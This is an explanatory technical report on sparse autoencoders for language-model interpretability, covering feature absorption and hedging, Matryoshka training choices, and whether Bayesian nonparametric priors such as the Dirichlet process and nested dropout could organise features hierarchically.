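# Bayesian nonparametric priors for discovering hierarchical features in neural network activations

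## What are features in model activations, and what is a Bayesian nonparametric prior?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking its internal states into pieces that people can understand, called features. In a language model, a feature might be "this token is a punctuation mark" or, more narrowly, "this token is a comma" (a token is the unit of text a model reads, such as a word or word fragment). The usual way to look for features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an internal state using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A known weakness of sparse autoencoders is that they tend to keep narrow features, such as the one for commas, but lose or damage broader ones, such as the one for punctuation marks.

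One repair, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, trains the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the state on its own. This pushes general features to the front, but someone has to choose how long the first part is. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used Bayesian nonparametric priors for a related problem, inferring groups from data without fixing the number of groups in advance. Some of these priors generate trees, with general nodes near the root and specific ones below, so they look like good candidates for organising a model's features. Whether they fit depends on what we mean by a feature and what the priors assume.

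### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model in which this vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. The neurons are hard to interpret individually. One of them responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

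Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They wrote each activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a vector of length one, the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is that activations have this form. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state it as three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a few of the $z_i$ are nonzero on any one input. The directions can't all be exactly orthogonal, because a 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 orthogonal directions. Storing more features than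 there are dimensions is called superposition. It makes the directions overlap, so a measurement of one feature is partly affected by others. This interference is tolerable only because so few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and the weights together. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a code $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximate activation:

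$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. In its classic form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code, averaged over many activations:

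$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The dictionary vectors need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match.

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish latents from features, the idealised concepts that the model represents, because a latent may not match one. An SAE's dictionary size is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and 40 is a typical value. Newer designs often drop the L1 penalty and fix L0 directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps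 the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

### How sparsity damages general features

Suppose the model has a direction $\mathbf{g}$ for "punctuation mark" and an orthogonal direction $\mathbf{s}$ for "comma". Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the activation on a comma contains $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$, while the activation on a full stop contains $\mathbf{g}$ but not $\mathbf{s}$. A researcher hopes for a dictionary with one latent for each direction. On a comma, both latents fire with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

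Another dictionary keeps reconstruction perfect everywhere but lowers the penalty on a comma from 2 to 1. The punctuation latent keeps its decoder vector $\mathbf{g}$, but its encoder vector becomes $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$. Its activation is still 1 on a full stop, but on a comma it is now $(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) = 0$. The comma latent's decoder vector becomes $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$, so it reconstructs the whole comma activation alone. The "punctuation" latent has become a "punctuation except commas" latent. This change is called feature absorption, and it can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

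Chanin and colleagues prove the general version. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and find that reconstruction stays exact throughout while the expected penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together and $p_{10}$ that the parent occurs alone. If 4% of tokens are commas and 6% are other punctuation, the penalty falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The proof lets dictionary vectors grow longer than one. Holding them to unit length shrinks the saving, since the comma latent must then fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, but that is still less than 2.

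Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the proof covers only a single one-parameter family of solutions, so it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs features. Trained SAEs do absorb them, though. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on synthetic data with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature (the child) so that it fired only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbing solution. Some absorption remained when the child fired alongside its parent only 95% of the time. In that case, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

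The same thing happens in real models. An SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to represent "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off had little effect. So the general feature was present and in use, but stored inside the specific latent. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates are less reliable than the direction of the trend, because they come from one spelling task and depend on thresholds set by hand.

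Feature splitting takes the same trade-off further. Given enough latents, an SAE can drop "punctuation mark" and keep separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each with its own copy of $\mathbf{g}$. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words in general, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Using a smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one, a fault known as feature hedging.

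Splitting does not by itself show that features are hierarchical. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, which had exactly two true features and no hierarchy. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. When a latent splits into ten narrower ones, the split may reflect a real hierarchy in the model, or it may happen only because finer pieces lower the loss.

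### The prior inside the SAE loss

Bayesian statistics describes learning as updating a probability distribution. The prior is the probability of each possible hidden state before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data given a particular hidden state. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each hidden state after seeing the data. The rescaling divides by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all hidden states, weighted by the prior.

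In the comma example, the prior probability that a token is a comma, before looking at an activation, is 4%. If a detector fires on 90% of commas and 1% of other tokens, the marginal likelihood of its firing is $0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.01 = 0.0456$, and the posterior probability that the token is a comma, given that the detector fired, is $0.036/0.0456$, or about 79%. The marginal likelihood here has only two terms, one for each hidden state, but summing over all possible groupings of a large dataset is infeasible, so most Bayesian methods approximate the sum.

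An SAE's loss already contains a prior. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make this explicit for language models, and Mencattini and colleagues write out the steps. Assume that an activation is a weighted sum of dictionary vectors plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that a code has prior probability proportional to $\exp(-\lambda' \sum_i |z_i|)$, so that large codes are improbable. Hold the dictionary fixed and leave out the offset. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

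$$-\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda' \sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\lambda'$. Minimising the loss means finding the most probable code, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A real SAE only approximates this estimate, because its encoder computes the code in one pass instead of solving the minimisation for each activation.

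The exponential of a sum is a product, so this prior treats every latent as independent of every other latent, and every token as independent of every other token. It therefore cannot represent the fact that commas are punctuation marks. On a comma, the faithful code has total size 2 and the absorbing code has size 1. Both fit the activation perfectly, so the absorbing solution gives the comma and its code a joint probability density $e^{\lambda'}$ times higher. Better optimisation will not remove absorption while this prior is in place. A prior that requires a parent to be active whenever its child is active would give the absorbing code probability zero.

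The L1 penalty is also a rather weak sparsity assumption. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, which, as *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) notes, is the least committal distribution with a given average absolute value. A "spike and slab" prior represents sparsity more faithfully because it puts a lump of probability at exactly zero, for latents that are off, and a smooth spread over the values of those that are on. MAP estimation fails with this prior because the density at the spike is infinite, so the estimate is the all-zero code whatever the data. TopK SAEs avoid this problem. According to *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), their encoder selects which latents are on, which replaces the soft prior with a hard limit on their number. Using a richer prior over which latents are on will probably require working with the whole posterior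 distribution, not just its peak.

### The Dirichlet process

A parametric model has a fixed structure, such as ten clusters. In *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007), a nonparametric model is one whose structure can grow as more data arrive. Despite its name, such a model has parameters, but their number isn't fixed. A Bayesian nonparametric prior is a prior over structures of unbounded size. The basic example is the Dirichlet process, which is used for clustering and is easiest to explain by analogy with seating customers at restaurant tables.

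Picture a restaurant with endlessly many tables. Customers are data points and tables are clusters. The first customer sits down anywhere. When the $n$th customer comes in, she chooses according to the rule

$$P(\text{join table } k) = \frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{open a new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of people already at table $k$. This is the Chinese restaurant process. Popular tables attract more customers, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily new ones open. Here is one possible evening with five customers and $\alpha = 1$:

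| Customer | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens table A | 1 |
| 2 | joins A | 1/2 |
| 3 | opens table B | 1/3 |
| 4 | joins A | 2/4 |
| 5 | joins B | 1/5 |

The probability of the whole seating is the product, 1/60. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, derive the general formula for $N$ customers at $K$ tables of sizes $N_1, \dots, N_K$:

$$P(\text{seating}) = \frac{\alpha^K \,(N_1-1)!\,(N_2-1)!\cdots(N_K-1)!}{\alpha\,(\alpha+1)\,(\alpha+2)\cdots(\alpha+N-1)}$$

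The probability of a seating arrangement depends only on the number of tables and their sizes. If customers 1 and 2 had shared one table and customers 3, 4 and 5 another, the individual steps would have had different probabilities, but their product would still be 1/60. The distribution is therefore exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the data points leaves every probability unchanged. This is useful because an algorithm can remove any data point, treat it as the last to arrive, and reseat it using the rule above, weighting each cluster by how well it fits the point.

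Exchangeability is also a limiting assumption for activations. It allows data points to depend on one another, since they share tables, but it ignores their order. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens of context explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. A Chinese restaurant process over tokens discards that information, as does the SAE's own prior.

Customer $n$ opens a new table with probability $\alpha/(n-1+\alpha)$, so the expected number of tables is the sum of these probabilities. For five customers and $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 \approx 2.28$. For large $N$ it grows very slowly, like $\alpha \ln N$. With $\alpha = 1$, eight billion activations would be expected to fill about 23 tables. To expect 131,072, the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, $\alpha$ would have to be near 9,600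 (using $\alpha \ln(1 + N/\alpha)$, because $\alpha \ln N$ overshoots when $\alpha$ is this large). The prior therefore favors some numbers of clusters over others even though it doesn't fix the number, but the data can pull the posterior away from these expectations.

The second way to describe the Dirichlet process starts with the cluster proportions. Take a stick of length one. Break off a random fraction $v_1$ and call that piece the weight of the first cluster. Break a fraction $v_2$ off what remains, and carry on forever. The $k$th weight is

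$$\theta_k = v_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} (1 - v_j),$$

where each $v_j$ is an independent draw from a Beta$(1, \alpha)$ distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and averages $1/(1+\alpha)$. If the first three fractions come out as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, with 0.15 of the stick left over. Earlier pieces tend to be bigger. With $\alpha = 1$ the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a larger $\alpha$ spreads the stick over more clusters.

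Each cluster also gets its own parameter, such as a mean activation, drawn from a base distribution. The weights and parameters together form a random probability distribution, and the Dirichlet process is the distribution it is drawn from. If each data point is assigned to a cluster at random according to the weights, averaging over all the ways the stick could break gives groupings with exactly the Chinese restaurant probabilities. The restaurant form is convenient for reassigning one point at a time, while the stick-breaking form gives explicit weights that can be cut off after a fixed number of breaks.

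### One cluster or several features

Every customer in the restaurant sits at exactly one table, so the process generates a partition. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012), in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, define a partition as a division of the data points into non-empty, non-overlapping groups that together include every point. Their example on six points is $\{\{1,3,4\},\{2\},\{5,6\}\}$. In a feature allocation, each point may instead belong to any finite number of groups, including none. Their example on the same six points is $\{\{2,3\},\{2,4,6\},\{3\},\{3\}\}$, where points 1 and 5 have no features and point 3 has three.

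Feature allocations suit activations better than partitions do, because each token can have several features at once. An SAE with an L0 of 40 describes each token with about forty latents, and a comma in French legal text has features for being a comma, being French and being legal text. A partition would need a separate cluster for every combination of features, and ten features that switch on and off independently already make 1,024 combinations. This rules out the plain Dirichlet process as a prior over SAE codes. The nested Chinese restaurant process adds a tree, but assigns each data point to a single path. The Indian buffet process generates feature allocations, but in its basic form it has no tree.

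Interpretability researchers want a coarse-to-fine feature allocation, meaning that a specific feature is active only when its general parent is active. For example, the set of comma tokens lies inside the set of punctuation tokens. The learned code must preserve this nesting, so the punctuation latent must stay on when the comma latent fires, with $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ in separate dictionary vectors. An absorbing SAE violates this requirement on every comma, even when its reconstruction is perfect.

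## How do Matryoshka autoencoders produce coarse-to-fine features, and which choices are arbitrary?

Absorption does not increase an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, because the comma latent supplies whatever the inactive punctuation latent leaves out. Bussmann and colleagues prevent this compensation during training by also scoring how well the first part of the dictionary reconstructs each activation without the rest. They adapted the idea from Matryoshka representation learning, which trains an embedding so that it still works when truncated.

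### The nested loss

Put the latents in a fixed order and choose prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary. Call this set of lengths $\mathcal{M}$. The Matryoshka loss adds up one reconstruction error per prefix:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

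The last term is an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which have stopped firing. For language models, Bussmann and colleagues control sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times K$ largest latent values in a batch of $B$ activations, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The encoder and BatchTopK each run once over the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the active latents that fall inside it. With only one prefix, the loss is that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

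In the earlier example, 4% of tokens are commas and 6% are other punctuation marks. Suppose the dictionary has two latents and the first prefix contains only the punctuation latent. If that latent fires on every punctuation mark, the prefix reconstructs $\mathbf{g}$ but misses $\mathbf{s}$ on commas, for an average error of $0.04 \times 1 = 0.04$. If the comma latent absorbs the punctuation feature, the punctuation latent doesn't fire on commas, so the prefix misses all of $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ there and the average error is $0.04 \times 2 = 0.08$. The full dictionary has zero error in both cases, so only the prefix term penalises absorption. Absorption can still lower the total loss if the active latent it frees on every comma reduces the error elsewhere by more than the prefix term increases it.

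The same loss also encourages the earliest latents to be general. With five prefixes, a latent in the shortest one affects all five reconstruction errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one. The shortest prefix also has few latents with which to reconstruct every kind of token, so its error is lower when those latents use directions that are useful on many tokens.

A latent is "general" here if it removes a lot of squared error, which isn't quite the word's ordinary meaning. Each latent reduces the loss by roughly how often it fires times how much error it removes each time. A latent for a very common word could therefore come earlier in the ordering than one for a broad but rare category.

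### What the experiments found

Bussmann and colleagues began with synthetic data whose 20 true features form a tree. Each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space and could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten prefix lengths per batch from a truncated Pareto distribution with shape 0.5, which favours short prefixes, and always included the full dictionary.

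Parent latents in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active when their children fired, unlike those in the ordinary SAE, and each latent's dictionary vector closely matched one true feature. But this test was easier than working with a language model, where the number of features and the average number active per input are unknown. Here, the Matryoshka SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true features, and its sparsity penalty adjusted automatically to reach the true average of 1.23 active features per input.

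On the small model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside specific ones for "Lily" and "Sue". The main test was on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text. Here the prefixes were fixed at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
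|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption rate comes from the first-letter spelling task described earlier, so it covers only one kind of hierarchy, but the difference is large. Reconstruction quality is slightly lower, and at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know the board features, the Matryoshka SAE was no better than other designs and got somewhat worse at high L0.

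Bussmann and colleagues also reported clear gains on two tests of whether latents isolate concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data and checks whether deleting a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier.

These gains are now weak evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that at some settings both scores fall as an SAE trains. On synthetic data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric, which remains the main evidence for Matryoshka training.

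### The free choices

The designer must choose the number of prefixes, their lengths (or the distribution to draw them from) and the weight on each error. Bussmann and colleagues varied these choices in shorter runs of 200 million tokens. These runs used 65,536 latents, except those comparing random and fixed prefixes, which used about 16,000.

| Choice | Main experiment | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
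|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prefixes | five | three | better downstream prediction, worse absorption and SCR |
| Number of prefixes | five | ten | slightly better absorption, much worse downstream prediction and automated interpretability |
| Loss weights | equal | proportional to the number of new latents | better downstream prediction, worse absorption and SCR |
| Prefix lengths | fixed | random, from a truncated Pareto | similar, slightly worse SCR and sparse probing |
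| Gradients between groups | allowed | blocked | better absorption at low L0, worse downstream prediction, sparse probing and SCR |

In the comparison of three, five and ten prefixes, the versions with more prefixes also have a smaller shortest prefix. At a width of 65,536, the shortest prefix has 8,192 latents with three prefixes, 2,048 with five and 384 with ten. The drop in absorption could therefore come from the number of prefixes or from the size of the shortest one.

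The evidence that fixed prefixes work better than random ones is also weak. Bussmann and colleagues found that random prefixes did slightly worse on SCR and on sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four inner prefixes, redrawing their lengths at each training step, and repeated each version with three random seeds. On SCR with few latents deleted, and on sparse probing with a single latent, a different version scored best with each seed. The versions differed reliably on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. The small differences between fixed and random prefixes may therefore be noise, and random prefixes may be just as good. Bussmann and colleagues also preferred fixed prefixes because random lengths can complicate training on several GPUs.

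The main Gemma-2-2B experiments used five prefix lengths and equal weights, all chosen by hand, instead of sampling prefixes. A better-justified version of Matryoshka training would therefore need to replace these choices as well as the Pareto distribution.

Lengths and weights are closely related, however. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which proposes an SAE with a strict order of latents, writes the Matryoshka loss as an average over a distribution $p(m)$ of prefix lengths:

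$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}_m\big] = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} p(m)\,\mathcal{L}_m,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the reconstruction error of the first $m$ latents. Doubling a prefix's weight has the same effect on the average loss as sampling it twice as often. Five fixed lengths with equal weights amount to a distribution that gives each of them probability 1/5 and every other length probability zero. Under this distribution, the loss doesn't care how the latents are ordered inside a group. Latents 1 and 2,048 could swap places without changing it.

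The auxiliary loss also involves a choice. Bussmann and colleagues train dead latents on the error left by the full dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, instead computes a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, so that a dead latent among the first 128 trains on the much larger error of its own prefix. This worked better, especially at low L0.

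### Why small prefixes mix correlated features

The worked example above compared two possible punctuation latents. There is a third, and it has a lower prefix error than either of them. Suppose the first latent points along $\mathbf{g} + \tfrac12\mathbf{s}$, so that it is mostly "punctuation" with some "comma" mixed in. Ignoring the offset, its average errors are:

| First latent | Average error of the one-latent prefix |
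|---|---|
| Punctuation, silent on commas (absorption) | 0.08 |
| Punctuation, firing on all punctuation marks | 0.04 |
| Punctuation mixed with half a comma | 0.02 |

The mixed direction is slightly wrong on every punctuation mark, while the pure direction is exactly right on full stops but misses a whole unit on commas. Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so the mixed direction has the lower loss. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this effect, known as feature hedging, on synthetic data.

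They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The parent fired 25% of the time, and the child fired only when the parent did, on 20% of those occasions. The latent learned the parent plus about a quarter of the child, close to the 0.24 that the table's calculation gives for these probabilities. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because mixing in the child never makes the latent fire more often. The latent included a negative amount of the second feature when the two were less likely to fire together than apart, and none of it when they were independent.

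Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new latents, and then continued training both the expanded SAE and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's dictionary vector should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. In one case, adding a latent for stylesheet links in web pages removed part of that latent's direction from an older latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used in those links and elsewhere.

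The shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, well inside the range where hedging is bad. The errors of the longer prefixes also shape its latents, though, so it is not quite equivalent to a separate narrow SAE. In the two-latent example, if the first latent lies along $\mathbf{g} + \tfrac12\mathbf{s}$, the full dictionary can't reconstruct both commas and full stops exactly, so the full-dictionary error pulls that latent back towards $\mathbf{g}$. Where the latent ends up depends on how heavily the loss weights each prefix's error.

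Chanin and colleagues base their proposed repair on this. They multiply the error of each prefix by a weight $\beta_m$. They tested synthetic data with one parent feature and three child features, using a prefix of one latent. Giving that prefix a weight of 0 produced absorption, and training it only on its own error produced hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two distortions roughly cancelled and the SAE recovered the true features almost exactly.

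The Gemma-2-2B experiments used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's. A multiple of about 0.75 worked best on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and absorption stayed low. This multiple gives weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest prefix to the largest. Ten SAEs were trained per setting, so the sparse probing and feature splitting results are probably not due to chance, but the TPP result deserves little trust.

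This seems to conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' conclusion that equal weights matter, but their alternative was much more extreme. Making weights proportional to the number of new latents would give the shortest of their five prefixes 1/17 of the weight of the last group, compared with about 1/3 here. The best weights may lie in between, but one set may not suit every feature. In the synthetic example, the right balance depends on how often parent and child fire together, and Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight can't always balance every pair.

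### Latents shared between levels

Hedging concerns what a short prefix learns. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects to how longer prefixes reuse it. Each longer prefix contains all the latents of the shorter ones, so a bad early latent becomes part of every later level. The paper calls such a latent's direction a nuisance direction, meaning that it helps reconstruction but corresponds to nothing meaningful.

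Their argument counts how many prefixes contain the latent at position $p$, a number they write as $C(p)$. In the five-prefix Gemma-2-2B setup, $C(p)$ is 5 for the first 2,048 latents and 1 for the last group. Zhao and colleagues compare the space spanned by each prefix with an ideal space of meaningful directions, and prove that nuisance directions at positions $p_1, \dots, p_q$ produce a total mismatch of at least

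$$2\sum_{i=1}^{q} C(p_i).$$

One nuisance direction incurs a penalty of at least 10 in the first group and at least 2 in the last. The proof assumes that the dictionary vectors are orthonormal and that each prefix is a linear projection with no sparsity. It also takes the nuisance directions as given, so it shows how far an early mistake spreads but not how often Matryoshka training makes one. Hedging could plausibly cause such mistakes, although a hedged latent mixes real features and is not a pure nuisance.

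Their alternative, SAE++, trains a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first, so that "truck" and "jeep" can share the parent "vehicle". On models that process images, concepts under the same parent were more similar in SAE++ than in a Matryoshka SAE. For Qwen3-VL, the similarity score was 0.78 against 0.58 on ImageNet and 0.98 against 0.46 on COCO, though the two methods almost tied on a dataset of colours. Amplifying a group of related latents also made the target concept appear in the model's description 71% of the time, against 41% for matched Matryoshka groups. But SAE++ learns to summarise similar directions, so a measure of similarity within groups favours it. The score also doesn't measure whether the parent is active whenever the child is, which is the property absorption destroys.

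The Matryoshka design sorts latents into levels but doesn't link them to parents. For example, nothing in the loss connects a comma latent in the third group to a punctuation latent in the first. To draw trees of latents, Bussmann and colleagues trained separate ordinary SAEs of increasing size and linked latents whose activations were similar enough. When a latent had several plausible parents, they kept only the closest one so that the result was a tree. A tree-structured prior would make those links part of the model.

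### Where Matryoshka training is used now

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest public collection of Matryoshka-trained SAEs, on December 19, 2025. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The release post mentions "a version of Matryoshka loss" intended to reduce absorption (Google DeepMind, 2025, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). Neither document gives the prefix lengths or the loss weights, so outside researchers can't tell where one level ends and the next begins. McDougall and colleagues report that earlier latents fire more often, but not in strict order of frequency.

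Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that general latents stay on when an input becomes more specific. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with SAEs for Gemma 3 in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". The latents that fired differed substantially from this expectation. The missing latents may not all be general, so this is only indirect evidence about absorption.

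The SAEBench benchmark suite also includes a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) started from this SAE and retrained seven times, each time carrying forward the early latents that mattered most for the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

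Other researchers train their own Matryoshka autoencoders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses three dictionary sizes and scales the prefixes to each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) trains one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and lists groups of 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Bussmann and colleagues list the same three numbers as prefix lengths, but here they add up to the full dictionary of 51,200, so they must be group sizes. The prefixes are therefore 6,144, 20,480 and 51,200.

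| SAE | Dictionary size | Prefix lengths | Shortest prefix as a share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720; 65,536 | 3.1% |
| *Feature Hedging*, Gemma-2-2B | 32,768 | 128; 512; 2,048; 8,192; 32,768 | 0.4% |
| *SynthSAEBench*, synthetic data | 4,096 | 128; 512; 2,048; 4,096 | 3.1% |
| *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Apertus-8B | 51,200 | 6,144; 20,480; 51,200 | 12% |
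| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 | about 16,000 to 1 million | not published | unknown |

The share of the dictionary in the shortest prefix varies thirtyfold across these SAEs. Even the two for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B differ eightfold.

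## Is a prefix-sampling distribution already a Bayesian prior?

Matryoshka training can draw new prefix lengths for each batch, an option that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also describes. This requires a probability distribution over lengths, which closely resembles a prior because it is chosen before seeing the data. If it is one, Bayesian methods for learning from data might replace the hand-chosen lengths. The mathematics supports the comparison, but the obvious ways of learning the distribution weaken or destroy the coarse-to-fine ordering it is supposed to produce.

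### Nested dropout

Prefix sampling is older than SAEs for language models. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, introduced it to sort the entries of an autoencoder's code by importance. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, with an independent coin flip for each unit. Nested dropout draws a single number $b$, the cut, and switches off every latent after it, so the network has to reconstruct the input from latents 1 to $b$. Rippel and colleagues used a geometric distribution for the cut:

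$$p(b) = \rho^{\,b-1}(1-\rho)$$

This amounts to going through the latents in order and stopping at each one with probability $1-\rho$. The average loss is $\sum_b p(b)\,\mathcal{L}_b$, where $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the reconstruction error using only the first $b$ latents. This is a Matryoshka loss that puts some weight on every prefix instead of only five.

Rippel and colleagues proved that a linear autoencoder trained with this nested dropout loss learns the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, in decreasing order of variance. This solution is unique up to sign, provided the dictionary vectors are orthogonal and of unit length and every cut has nonzero probability. The exact probabilities don't matter because the first $b$ principal components give the best $b$-latent reconstruction for every $b$, so a single solution minimises all the prefix errors at once.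 An ordinary linear autoencoder also finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but its individual latents are arbitrary because any invertible mixing of them reconstructs the data equally well.

This reasoning does not hold for SAEs because of hedging, which makes the best first latent for a one-latent prefix different from the best first latent for the full dictionary. The distribution of cuts therefore affects what an SAE learns, even though it does not change the linear optimum.

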